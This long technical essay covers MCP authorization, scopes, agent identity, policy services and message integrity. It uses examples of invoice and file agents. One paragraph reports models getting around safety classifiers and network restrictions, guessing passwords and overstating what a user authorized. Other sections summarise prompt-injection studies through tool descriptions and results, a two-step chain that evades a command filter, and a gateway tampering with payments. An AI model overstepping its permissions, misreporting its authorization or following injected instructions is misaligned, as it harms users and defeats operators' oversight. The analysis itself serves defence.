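| Ordinary MCP token | nobody | the authorization server's record of the user and client |
| Token exchange with `act` | the authorization server | its signature on the current agent's name |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | nobody, unless the company adds rules for `act` | the access token, but not the identity provider's statement |
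| Workload identity | the platform that runs the agent | the platform's signature, if the server receives the credential and trusts the platform |

Common standards for agent identity are still some way off. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis.

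### Are the host's own records enough?

A host's developers might object that the tool server doesn't need any of this, because the host already keeps records. Heron's logs can show which agent made each call, what it had just read and whether the employee confirmed the action, while a token contains far less detail. A signed `act` field may also add less assurance than it seems to, because if Heron holds the credentials of all its agents, it chooses which actor token to send, and the authorization server may sign a false statement about which agent is calling.

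The objection is right for a company that runs both Heron and the file store, gives every agent the same access and only needs to investigate problems afterwards. The company should keep the logs where the agents can't alter them, and both systems need a shared identifier for each call. The JSON-RPC `id` isn't enough, because clients can reuse it.

Heron's records don't help the file store treat agents differently. If only the invoice agent may delete invoices, the file store has to identify the calling agent before it deletes one. The company could enforce the rule inside Heron instead, but the file store would then have no protection if Heron applied the rule incorrectly.

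Records are also less useful when another company runs the file store. That company's staff can't normally read Heron's logs, so after a damaging deletion they would have to request the logs from the company whose agent may have caused it. If an attacker has taken over Heron, those logs may be false. Separate workload identities could limit the damage, because the attacker couldn't pose as an agent whose credentials Heron couldn't access.

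## Permission for each call and permission for the whole connection

Even an operator who knows exactly which employee, program and agent sent a request still has to decide whether to carry it out. That can take three decisions:

1. Admission: may this client use the server at all?
2. Tool: may it use this particular tool?
3. Call: may it make this call, with these arguments, now?

A valid token lets a client connect to the server. Scopes can limit which tools the client may call, if the operator defines them finely enough. MCP has no standard way to express rules about the call itself, so the server's developer has to write any that are needed. Tigera compares a scope such as `mcp:tools` to a building key, which lets people in but doesn't control what they do inside.

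A server that decides only whether to admit a client gives *session-wide permission*. It treats all calls under one connection or grant the same way, whether they read a file or delete a folder.

### Checking the token is not judging the call

MCP's OAuth procedure requires a token check on every HTTP request, but that check does not necessarily amount to permission for each call. Suppose the file store has a single scope, `files:all`, and Larch sends 40 requests in an hour: 39 searches and one deletion of last year's invoices. The file store runs the same checks on all 40 requests and gets the same answer, because none of the checks involves the tool's name or arguments.

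Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, argue that the removal of sessions in July 2026 makes every call its own authorization decision. They are right about servers that identified the caller during the opening handshake and then relied on the session, because those servers must now identify the caller on every request. The rest of their argument describes what a careful operator should build, but the standard doesn't require it. The November 2025 revision already required a token on every request, and a server that let any valid token call any tool could comply then and still can.

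Closing a session never ended the grant, because the client could open another with the same token. Session-wide permission now lasts as long as the grant. Larch's access token expires after an hour, but a refresh token would let Larch get new ones without asking the employee. The authorization server decides whether to issue refresh tokens, and the Model Context Protocol lets it investigate the client first, since a malicious client could declare that it supports them. The Agentic AI Foundation presents the July guidance on refresh tokens as support for agents with long-running tasks. Refresh tokens also mean that an approval given in January for one search could allow a deletion in June, if the scope covers both. A server that uses API keys has the same problem until someone cancels the key.

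### How a client gets its scopes

The 401 error that starts the sign-in "should" list the scopes that the refused request needs, such as `files:read`, and Larch should then ask for those.

If the 401 response names no scopes, Larch should request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list the file store publishes. Under the Model Context Protocol, this list should contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic use, although the field's name could be read as meaning every scope the server supports. If a developer does list them all, clients will request permission to delete files before the user has searched for one.

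The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists this as a common mistake. Its rationale for the fallback is that a general-purpose client can't judge which of an unfamiliar server's scopes it needs, so the choice is left to the authorization server and the user. This works best if the consent page lets the user refuse individual scopes. Otherwise the user must accept the whole list or not use the server.

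If Larch later calls a tool that its token doesn't cover, the file store should send a response like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:write",
  error="insufficient_scope",
  resource_metadata="https://files.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

This starts *step-up authorization*, in which the client requests a token with more scopes and then repeats the call. A client acting for a user should attempt it, while a client acting on its own behalf may give up. The server should name all the scopes the call needs in a single response, because naming them one at a time would send the user back to the consent page repeatedly.

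### Why scopes accumulate

An ordinary morning with Larch might go like this:

1. At 09:00 the employee asks Larch to find a report. The file store asks for `files:read`, the employee approves, and Larch gets a token with that scope.
2. At 09:20 the employee asks Larch to correct a typo in the report. The file store refuses the call and asks for `files:write`.
3. Larch combines its earlier scopes with the new one and requests both. The employee approves.
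4. Larch gets a token with `files:read` and `files:write` and saves the correction.
5. For the rest of the day, Larch sends that token, or a renewed one with the same scopes, with every search.

The employee wanted to change one word, but Larch can now change any file that the employee's account can change. If Larch starts with the scopes S and receives the challenges C₁, C₂ and C₃, it ends up requesting S ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃, and no step in the flow removes a scope. The Model Context Protocol lists this union as a step in the flow, although the surrounding text says only that clients "should" keep their earlier scopes.

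Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* shows why the rule exists. Soormally connected a server for employee records to the example client in the official TypeScript SDK. The client had a token with `employees:read` and tried to update a record, so the server asked for `employees:write`. The client requested only the new scope and lost the old one. When its next read failed, it requested `employees:read` alone and lost permission to write, and the browser kept opening for another sign-in.

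Under MCP at the time, servers were supposed to prevent this by repeating the client's existing scopes in each challenge. Soormally objected that the server would have to track those scopes, and proposed that the client combine them with the new ones instead. The July 2026 revision takes that approach. It fixes the loop and suits servers that keep no memory between requests, but it also means that a correct client normally accumulates scopes.

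The rule also has an odd effect when a user refuses a scope. The union includes scopes that the client previously *requested*, so, taken literally, the rule would put the refused scope on the next consent page too. The security guidance tells clients to remember recent refusals, but only to avoid repeated loops.

The authorization server has the most power to narrow a token. It may issue fewer scopes than the client requested, and the tool server should accept the reduced token. For example, the authorization server could let `files:write` lapse after an hour and renew only `files:read`. The employee would then have to approve writing again the next time Larch needed it. OAuth also lets a client ask for fewer scopes when it renews a token. A client could also keep separate tokens for reading and writing, and send the narrower one when it is enough. MCP's step-up flow doesn't describe either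 of these client practices.

The file store can't remove a scope from a token, but it can ask for precise scopes and refuse a call that the token would allow. The security guidance warns developers against relying on a token's scopes without adding their own checks.

Permissions can also build up on the server's side. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as developers add features and keep requesting them after those features are retired. A user who approves such a server today may be granting access for a tool that no longer exists.

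### Reading the ledger and moving money

Tigera's example of a finance server shows why it matters how the operator divides permissions. The server has two tools, `read_ledger`, which shows the company's accounts, and `transfer_funds`, which sends money. The company has a reporting client, which should only read, and a payments client, which should also pay regular suppliers.

The operator could define one scope for everything, `finance:all`, or a scope for each tool, `ledger:read` and `funds:transfer`. The operator could also keep the two separate scopes and add a rule that the server transfers at most $500 at a time, and only to payees on an approved list.

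| Call | One scope for everything | A scope for each tool | Scopes plus a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting client reads the ledger | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The reporting client sends $300 to a regular supplier | allowed | refused | refused |
| The payments client sends $300 to a regular supplier | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The payments client sends $90,000 to an unknown account | allowed | allowed | refused |

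Separate scopes stop the reporting client from paying anyone, but they don't help with the case in the last row, because both payments use the same tool. *ToolFence* (2026), a proposed guard for AI agents, makes the same point about a tool called `send_money`. Once that tool is on the list of permitted tools, the model can still fill in any recipient.

The operator could try requiring another scope for large payments. MCP lets a server decide which scopes a call needs based on its arguments, so the finance server could require `funds:transfer-large` whenever the amount exceeds $500. The user would have to approve the first large payment. But the client would then keep the scope, and the next large payment could go through without a new approval, even to a different payee.

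A rule on amount and payee also has gaps. A client allowed to send $500 at a time can do so 180 times and move $90,000. To prevent this, the server needs a daily total, which all its copies must share if several run behind a load balancer. The server must also check the receiving account, because a caller could put a familiar supplier's name beside a stranger's account number.

Some operators instead tell the model which tools it may use and rely on it to comply. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested this with three models and 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was forbidden. Without guidance, the models chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68.5% of cases. With an explicit list of permitted tools, the rate varied by model and was still as high as 37%. The tasks were designed to encourage forbidden choices, so these rates don't predict how often models would make them in ordinary work, but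 they do show that an instruction is a poor substitute for a permission check.

The same study put a proxy between the agents and the tools. The proxy removed forbidden tools from the list given to the model and blocked calls to them, which brought the rate of forbidden calls to zero. That result follows from the design, and it applies only to which tools the agents called, not to the arguments they passed.

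A finance server can filter its own tool list in the same way, because MCP allows the list to depend on the permissions sent with the request. It must still check each call, since a client can call a tool that wasn't on the list it received. It should also mark a filtered list as private. The July revision requires servers to specify whether shared caches may store the list, and Nwodo and Garg warn that the wrong setting could show one user's tools to another user.

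### Putting the limit in the token

Scopes are short names, so they are a clumsy way to express "up to $500 to supplier 318". *Rich Authorization Requests*, the Internet standard RFC 9396, lets a client ask for permission in a structured form:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "locations": ["https://finance.example.com/mcp"],
    "actions": ["transfer"],
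    "payee": "supplier-318",
    "max_amount": "500.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }]
}
```

The `type` determines which fields the authorization server should expect. `locations` and `actions` are common fields from the standard, and the finance company would define the last three itself. The authorization server can show the payee and the limit on its consent page, then include the approved details in the token. When a call to `transfer_funds` arrives, the finance server compares the call's arguments with those details.

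This works well for a payment that the user knows about in advance. The user sees what the money is for, and a thief can't use a stolen token to pay anyone else. But the token may still work more than once, so the finance server has to record which payments it has already made. An agent that learns whom to pay while processing bills would also need a new approval for each new payee.

MCP's authorization rules don't build on RFC 9396. A general-purpose client wouldn't recognize a `supplier_payment`, and MCP's 403 response can list missing scopes but has no field for missing payment details. A draft by Lombardo (2025) would let a server request those details. For now, the method suits a company that controls the client, the authorization server and the finance server.

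### Asking a policy service

The finance server can instead decide whether to allow a call when it arrives. The simplest version is a few lines of code inside `transfer_funds` that compare the amount and payee with the limits. A company with many servers may prefer to keep its rules in one place, so it can change a limit without editing every tool.

Babeanu, in *The missing piece in MCP Authorization*, recommends AuthZEN, an OpenID standard for this arrangement. A *policy enforcement point* stands in front of each tool and stops the call until it has an answer. A *policy decision point* holds the rules and gives the answer. For a payment from Heron, the finance server might send this question:

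```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "employee-2093" },
  "action": { "name": "transfer_funds" },
  "resource": { "type": "account", "id": "operating-account" },
  "context": {
    "client_id": "https://heron.example.com/client.json",
    "payee": "supplier-318",
    "amount": "300.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }
}
```

The finance server takes the employee and client from the verified token and the payee and amount from the call. The policy service replies with `{"decision": true}` or `{"decision": false}`. AuthZEN can also return a list. In Babeanu's example, a tool sends a query for the documents a user named Alice may read, and the service returns two document numbers. The file store could use such a list to leave confidential files out of search results.

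Babeanu argues that tokens for MCP will stay coarse because an authorization server can't know what a newly registered client should be able to do. A policy service avoids this problem by judging each call when it is made. It can use facts that change after the user's approval, such as the day's total or a supplier's removal from the approved list. It also requires no change to the client, which makes it much easier to introduce than Rich Authorization Requests, but the user may never see the rule it applies.

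The enforcement point could be a gateway that reads the tool's name from the `Mcp-Name` header. Nwodo and Garg consider this only a coarse filter and want the detailed check inside the tool, against the real arguments. The July revision also lets a server have clients copy chosen arguments into headers, so a gateway could read the amount without reading the body. But if clients can reach the finance server directly, they can bypass the gateway's check.

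### How finely deployed servers divide permissions

No available survey measures how many scopes deployed servers define or how many servers check arguments. In the census by Zhou and colleagues, fewer than a third of live remote servers used OAuth, so at most that share could use MCP's procedure for requesting and adding scopes.

In *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues examined the credentials that servers use to reach other services. They collected 1,609 open-source servers, randomly selected 200, and traced which outside functions each tool could call. A language model identified the functions that involved privileges, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

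| How the server gets its permission | Servers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| API token | 95 |
| No explicit authorization | 85 |
| Password | 9 |
| OAuth | 6 |
| Other | 5 |

Many services let one API token call every function. Others offer narrower tokens, but Zhang and colleagues report that users often choose the broadest one to save trouble. A finance server with such a token could make any payment that the bank's interface allows, whatever scopes the server requires from its own clients. The servers without explicit authorization relied on the user to approve calls in the host, and many of them worked on the user's own machine.

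The servers made an average of 40.74 privileged calls each, but one Amazon server accounts for more than 2,000 of the roughly 8,150 calls. Without it, the average is below 31. About 40% of the calls only fetched public material from the internet, but 11% ran commands or read and wrote local files, and another 11% changed data on remote services.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring session-wide permission in a larger study, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. They analysed the code of 6,137 open-source servers, following each tool from the incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command. Where the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, they ran the tool to see whether the call succeeded. Of these servers, 2,846 (46.4%) either lacked authorization or stored an earlier decision and reused it for later calls. Some servers for Slack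 and for Amazon's cost reports, for example, loaded a powerful credential at startup and used it for every call, whoever sent it.

Huang and colleagues call all these servers vulnerable. For a local server with one user, reusing a permission decision may be harmless, because there is nobody else to confuse with that user. Reuse is dangerous when other programs can reach the server. The study also doesn't show that the remaining servers check each call adequately. A server could verify the caller every time and still let that caller send any amount to anyone.

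### The costs of finer permission

Each new scope can mean another consent page. The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns that users may abandon pages that list too many permissions, but a series of short pages is also tiresome, and people may stop reading them. As a compromise, the guidance recommends that a server ask for the scopes a call needs together with related ones that users commonly need at the same time. Users are then interrupted less often, but they grant some permissions before any call needs them.

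Consent pages are also weaker evidence than they seem. WorkOS points out that MCP's step-up flow widens a token's scopes but doesn't establish how recently or how strongly a person proved they were present. RFC 9470, a separate standard that MCP doesn't include, covers that.

For a large payment, the finance server could use *URL mode elicitation*, an MCP feature that sends the user to a web page:

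1. The server holds the payment and returns a link to its own approval page.
2. The employee opens the page and logs in, and the server confirms that this is the person named in the token.
3. The page shows the payee and the amount, and the employee approves.
4. The client repeats the original call, and the server checks that the arguments match what the employee approved.

When the server keeps its own record of the approval, it doesn't depend on an answer that the client filled in. It must also check that the amount in the repeated call matches the amount approved, because otherwise the client could get approval for $600 and repeat the call with $90,000. An employee who had to approve every $20 payment this way would soon want the requirement turned off, so it makes sense only above some limit.

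Software support is uneven too. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report from February, describes a version of the code editor Cursor that offered no way to approve an extra scope, so the user had to log out and start again. A server that divides its permissions finely will frustrate people who use clients like this, which gives its developer a reason to request every permission at the start.

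The February notice for the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) said that server developers had no guidance on how to define and manage scopes for tools, so each had to work it out alone. It also said that servers increasingly open a stream of events as soon as a call arrives, which requires sending the HTTP status first. If a scope then turns out to be missing, it is too late to send a 403. A proposal by SamMorrowDrums (2026), *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, would have the official TypeScript SDK check a tool's declared scopes before running it, but limits that depend on a call's arguments would still need their own code. The proposal was still open in May.

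Delay is a smaller problem when no person is involved. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* added less than 2 milliseconds to each request, so a task with 50 calls would take less than a tenth of a second longer. A policy service on another machine would take longer. The operator must also decide what happens when that service is unavailable, since refusing every call stops the company's payments and allowing every call removes the protection. An agent that needs a person to approve a new scope at midnight may have to wait until morning.

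Rules are hardest to enforce when they depend on facts the server doesn't have. The finance server can detect that a call would send $300 to supplier 318, but not whether the employee asked for that payment or the agent took the instruction from a malicious email. To enforce a rule that Heron's reporting agent may never transfer money, the server also needs a verified identity for that agent, which an ordinary MCP token doesn't contain. The company could connect the finance server to its invoice system and allow only payments that match an approved invoice, but it would then have to maintain that connection and keep the invoice records accurate.

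The host has more information about what the user wanted, and *ToolFence* uses it. Before the agent starts work, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text in an email or document can't influence it. This call produces a plan that can fix the recipient of a payment and limit the number of calls. A monitor then blocks any call that doesn't fit the plan. If the employee asked Heron to pay one bill, the monitor could stop a second payment that the finance server's own rules would allow. But the finance server can't confirm that a host runs such a monitor, so it still needs its own limits on amount and payee.

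## Why broad permission matters more when agents act on their own

The finance server would need such limits less if the employee chose every payment. Suppose instead that the employee connects Heron to the finance server in January, approves one scope for reading the ledger and moving money, and tells the invoice agent to pay the company's bills as they arrive. From then on, the agent reads each bill, decides what the company owes and pays it. The argument for narrow permission in a case like this has four premises:

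1. The employee consents once, before the agent knows what it will do.
2. Text that the agent reads can change what it does, and so can its own errors.
3. The finance server receives the same valid token either way.
4. The agent can make many calls before a person looks at any of them.

If all four are true and something goes wrong, the agent can do any damage that the token and the server's own rules allow, regardless of what the employee wanted in January.

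### One approval and one token

The premises about consent and the token largely follow from how OAuth works. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth captures consent only when the user grants access, and that the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Step-up authorization adds approvals only when the agent needs a new scope.

The token is also the same whether the invoice agent pays a real supplier or, misled by a malicious email, a stranger.

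State handles have a similar weakness. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that an outsider who plants or reads a handle through prompt injection holds a valid credential. This is true only if the server accepts the handle from anyone who presents it, which MCP's guidance forbids. But a server that ties each handle to a user will accept it from that user's agent, even when the agent is following an outsider's instructions.

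### What can change an agent's choices

An attacker can put instructions in an MCP tool's description, which the model reads before it makes any call, or in a tool's result, such as the text of a bill. Only experiments can show whether outsiders can steer agents this way.

*MCPTox* (2025) tested malicious tool descriptions alongside 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, using 1,312 malicious test cases, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) used tool descriptions to make agents send an extra call to a logging tool after finishing the user's task. Both attacks require the user to connect to a server that the attacker controls, so a company that allows only a few trusted servers is less exposed.

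Malicious results are harder to avoid, because even an honest email server delivers messages from strangers. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious results along with 24 other types of attack on MCP systems. It ran nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same agent software, so differences in outcome came from the models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked at longer jobs outside MCP, in which agents typed shell commands to fix or install software. It hid instructions, such as one to upload a private key, in files, terminal output and other material that the agent would meet during the job.

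| Test | Models | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPTox*: tool descriptions | 20 | 36.5% | up to 72.8% |
| Birhan and colleagues: all 25 attack types | 9 | 64.4% | 44.3% to 81.6% |
| Birhan and colleagues: tool results only | 9 | 61.5% | 20% to 100% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: material met during long jobs | 19 | 19.6% | 3.2% to 41.9% |

The averages aren't comparable, because each team chose its own attacks and models. The 64.4% figure is also a poor measure of how easily text misleads a model, since it includes attacks that bypass the model, such as one that redirected the network connection and succeeded every time. The trials that put malicious text in tool results are more relevant here. The two Claude models followed the text in 20% of those trials, while Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5 Mini followed it in all of them. Birhan and colleagues point out that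 these rates apply once an attack has reached the agent, so they don't show how often agents encounter one in practice.

Some newer models do much better. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had collected from public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

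Agents also overstep their permissions when no attacker is involved. While monitoring its internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model sometimes trying to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version of the model guessed passwords after an accidental logout. According to commentary in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what its user had authorized in order to get past a block. A server that relied on the agent's own account of its permissions would have accepted these claims.

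### Many calls before a person looks

Even a small chance of error adds up over many calls. If each call independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful call in *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 calls and about 63% after 1,000. A person making payments by hand might take months to reach 1,000, but an agent could do it in a day.

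The calls are probably not independent, though, because those within one task draw on the same material. If the agent accepts a forged bill with new bank details for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier may go to the wrong account. Other tasks may involve no outside text.

Tests of repeated attacks also suggest that failures cluster in certain situations, although they count an attacker's attempts and not an agent's ordinary calls. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Fable 5.1, with Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, and 2.05% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same independent chance, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the scenarios, but it did so in 18. In an older test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*,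 a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time and at least one of 100 attempts worked 63% of the time, where independence would predict about 99%.

The risk changes when harmful calls cluster within tasks. Suppose Heron's 1,000 calls belong to 20 tasks of 50 calls each, and each task has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, in which case all 50 of its calls are harmful. The average is still one harmful call per thousand, but the chance of any harm at all falls from 63% to about 2%. This weakens the claim that a busy agent will almost certainly do damage, but there is more reason to set a daily limit, because it could stop most of the 50 payments in a failed task.

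Longer tasks don't necessarily carry more risk. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more often against models that took more steps (a correlation of about 0.50), but for any one model, the length of the run made no difference. However, they generally hid one malicious instruction per run, so a longer run didn't expose the agent to more attackers. An agent that reads new bills from outsiders every week is exposed to more potential attackers the longer it runs.

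### When every call passes its own check

A server might try to contain all this by checking each call separately. That fails if the harm comes from a sequence of calls. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe a server with two tools, `write_file` and `execute_command`. The second refuses dangerous commands, such as the one for deleting files. An attacker can get around this in two steps:

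1. Use `write_file` to save a script containing the forbidden command.
2. Use `execute_command` to run the script. The tool checks only the text of the command it receives, which now contains nothing forbidden.

Zha and colleagues built a program that searches a server's code for such chains, using a language model to propose candidates and fixed rules to filter them. It reported 20 chains in a sample of 100 open-source servers. The researchers tested these by hand, and 19 worked, on nine of the servers. When they ran only the last tool in each working chain, from the same starting point, it never caused the harm. Three existing scanners found no chains on these servers because they examine tools one at a time.

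In one chain, an agent connected to a widely used browser-control server could open an attacker's page, click its file-selection button and upload a private file from the user's machine. The server's developers first told the researchers the problem was outside the project's security scope, but fixed how the server handles uploads about two weeks later.

The study shows that harmful chains exist and that someone who can call the tools can carry out those chains. It doesn't measure how often a prompt injection would lead a model through all the steps. The program reported 8,422 chains across 10,121 servers, but most are unconfirmed, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is. The program covered only chains within a single server.

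Narrow scopes can break some chains. If writing files and running commands need separate scopes, an agent that only edits documents never gets the scope for running commands. An agent that needs both can still complete the chain, unless `execute_command` also blocks files that the same caller has just written. To enforce that, the server would need a record, shared by all its copies, of who wrote each file.

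### Ordinary applications, approval prompts and better models

Ordinary OAuth applications have held broad grants for years too. A photo-printing service with full access to a file store could delete everything in it, and the token wouldn't show the store whether the user wanted that. But if the service's code only reads photos, its permission to delete goes unused unless its developers change the code or an attacker finds a serious bug. An agent chooses among all its tools as it works, so an attacker may need only a persuasive email to make it use a permission it has never used before. The difference is one of degree, because a hacked printing service is just as dangerous as a manipulated agent, and an agent whose host offers it only two tools is not much riskier than an ordinary program.

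Hosts can also ask the user to approve each call. This works well for rare, important actions if the user sees exactly what the agent is about to do. Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients against malicious tool descriptions and found that five did not check the descriptions. Claude Desktop and Cline asked for approval, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long arguments in full. In one demonstration, the stolen credentials were in the off-screen part of the argument. The researchers also warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts start to click through them. They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but nearly all their tests used one model, so the results can't support that comparison.

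Approving calls one by one is also a weak defence against harmful chains of calls. A user who sees a request to save a script and later a request to run it may find nothing wrong with either.

Some hosts now leave more of this work to software. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the default setting inspects tool results for injected instructions and blocks calls that look dangerous. A similar combination stopped every attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Other automated defences do less well. When Birhan and colleagues had a separate model scan the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results, the attack success rate fell from 80.6% to 41.2%. That test used eight attack types and ran each variant once, so the figures are rough. A result can also be scanned only after the tool has run, which is too late to undo a payment. The finance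 server can't confirm that a host uses any of these defences.

The most serious objection is that models are improving quickly. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, without safeguards, attacks in the browser scenarios succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. If this continues, prompt injection may become rare for users of the best models.

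A low success rate for one set of attacks may not last. In July, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its prompt injection attempts on Opus 5 in coding scenarios, without the injection detectors. In September, Anthropic reported 2.68% for the same model in the same kind of test. A stronger attacker or different scenarios could explain the rise, and real attackers can change their methods too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

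Better models also don't fix every weakness in the software around them. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a browser-based relative of MCP and compared older models with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on only four tasks. Attacks that exploited tool registration worked 94% to 100% of the time on the newer models, almost as often as on the older ones. Some attacks that relied on a misleading description became less effective.

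A server can't verify which model is behind a request, which gives its operator another reason not to rely on better models. A customer may connect Fable 5.1 today and a much weaker model tomorrow under the same grant. But the operator controls the limits, and a limit on the daily total caps the loss whichever model makes the calls.

### Harm within a permitted call

Narrow permission can't prevent harm within its limits. If the finance server allows payments of up to $500 to approved suppliers, the invoice agent can still pay a $300 bill twice. The server could catch the duplicate by comparing invoice numbers. An agent with permission to edit one report can put the wrong figures in it, and the server has no similar test for whether a sales figure is right.

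Read access can be harmful too. Suppose Larch is allowed to read the employee's files and, through a different server, post messages to the company's chat. A malicious document contains instructions to copy a confidential report into a channel that outside contractors can see, and the model follows them. The file store receives a permitted request to read a file, and the chat server receives a permitted request to post a message. Neither has enough information to recognize the leak. Limiting Larch to one folder would protect the other folders, but the report could still leak if it were in the folder Larch can read.

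A permitted tool may also return more than the task needs. Birhan and colleagues included this among their attacks, and it succeeded in 92.6% of trials on average. For example, an agent might ask for a customer's phone number and receive the whole customer record, and an injected instruction could then lead the agent to send that record elsewhere. A scope that allows the lookup doesn't limit what it returns, so the server's developer has to trim the reply.

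Operators can make some of this damage reversible. The file store can keep earlier versions of every file, and the finance server can hold payments until the evening so that someone can cancel them. Neither measure helps once a confidential report has reached an outsider.

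## Whether a message arrives unchanged

The finance server's limits apply to the amount in the request it receives, which may differ from the amount that Heron sent. *Message integrity* is assurance that nobody altered a message between its sender and its receiver. It is separate from three other properties:

- Secrecy: outsiders can't read the message.
- Freshness: the message isn't a copy of an earlier one.
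- Truth: the content is right, for example because the company really owes the supplier $100.

A payment request can arrive exactly as Heron sent it and still be a repeat of yesterday's, or the result of a forged bill.

### What TLS protects

MCP has no integrity check for a whole message, so it relies on the connection to detect changes. Over HTTPS, the client and server use TLS to set up shared secret keys, which protect every piece of data they send. If someone on the network changes even one bit, the receiver detects it and closes the connection. An outsider also can't repeat or reorder data within the connection.

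*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) points out that this protection covers only one connection, and a request may cross several. Many companies put a gateway in front of their tool servers. The gateway decrypts each request, inspects it and sends it on over a second connection. The user's employer may also run an inspection device that decrypts staff traffic, and the tool server's operator may not know about it.

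The July 2026 revision doesn't change this. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the routing headers, load balancers had to decrypt a request and parse its whole body to find out which tool it called. The headers let them skip the parsing, but HTTPS encrypts headers along with the body, so load balancers must still decrypt the request to read them.

Some connections don't use TLS. The security rules on the Model Context Protocol's transport page cover the `Origin` header, local addresses and authentication, but don't require HTTPS for the server's address. OAuth requires TLS for bearer tokens, so the missing requirement mainly affects servers without authentication. Plain HTTP is usually harmless when client and server run on the same machine, but on an office network, anyone who controls a router could change the messages.

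TLS also does not protect a message inside the host, before the client encrypts it. A malicious add-on in Heron could change an amount at that stage, after the model has chosen it. The finance server would then receive the altered amount exactly as the client sent it.

### A payment of 100 becomes 1,000

Suppose the finance server allows payments of up to $5,000, and an intruder has taken over the gateway in front of it.

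1. The invoice agent decides to pay supplier 318 $100, and Heron sends the call to the gateway over TLS.
2. The gateway decrypts the request and finds the arguments `{"payee": "supplier-318", "amount": 100}`.
3. The intruder's code changes `100` to `1000` and leaves the access token alone.
4. The gateway sends the request to the finance server over a second TLS connection.
5. The finance server checks the token, the scope, the payee and the limit, and pays $1,000.

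Every check succeeds because none of them detects the change. The authorization server signed the token before the agent chose an amount, and both TLS connections delivered the data as it was sent. A DPoP proof wouldn't detect the change either, because it doesn't cover the request body.

If Heron uses a bearer token, the intruder doesn't have to wait for a payment, because the gateway can read the token and use it to write its own requests. To protect itself against the gateway, the finance server must require every request to include something the gateway can't produce.

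### Sending the same message again

The intruder could also send the unchanged payment five times, which is called a *replay*. The unique JSON-RPC `id` on each MCP request doesn't prevent this, because the server doesn't have to remember the `id` of a finished call. Even if the server did remember it, the intruder could change the `id` from 7 to 8, because nothing protects it from alteration. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is therefore wrong to state that the `id` prevents replay within a session.

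Honest clients may also repeat a call under a new `id`. The July revision requires this when the response stream breaks, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. The server treats the broken stream as a cancellation and should stop work, but it may already have sent a payment. The NSA's guidance, quoted in TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, notes that MCP doesn't directly enforce *idempotency*, the property that repeating a request has no further effect.

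The finance server can stop both replays and accidental repeats by paying each invoice number only once. An intruder who can alter the request could still change the number, so this defence also depends on integrity.

### Headers that must match the body

When the routing headers and body disagree, a server using the July 2026 revision must return HTTP status 400 and an error called `HeaderMismatch`:

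```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "error": {
    "code": -32020,
    "message": "Header mismatch: Mcp-Name header value 'read_ledger' does not match body value 'transfer_funds'"
  }
}
```

The original proposal gave this error the code -32001, so a developer who works from the proposal will use the wrong number.

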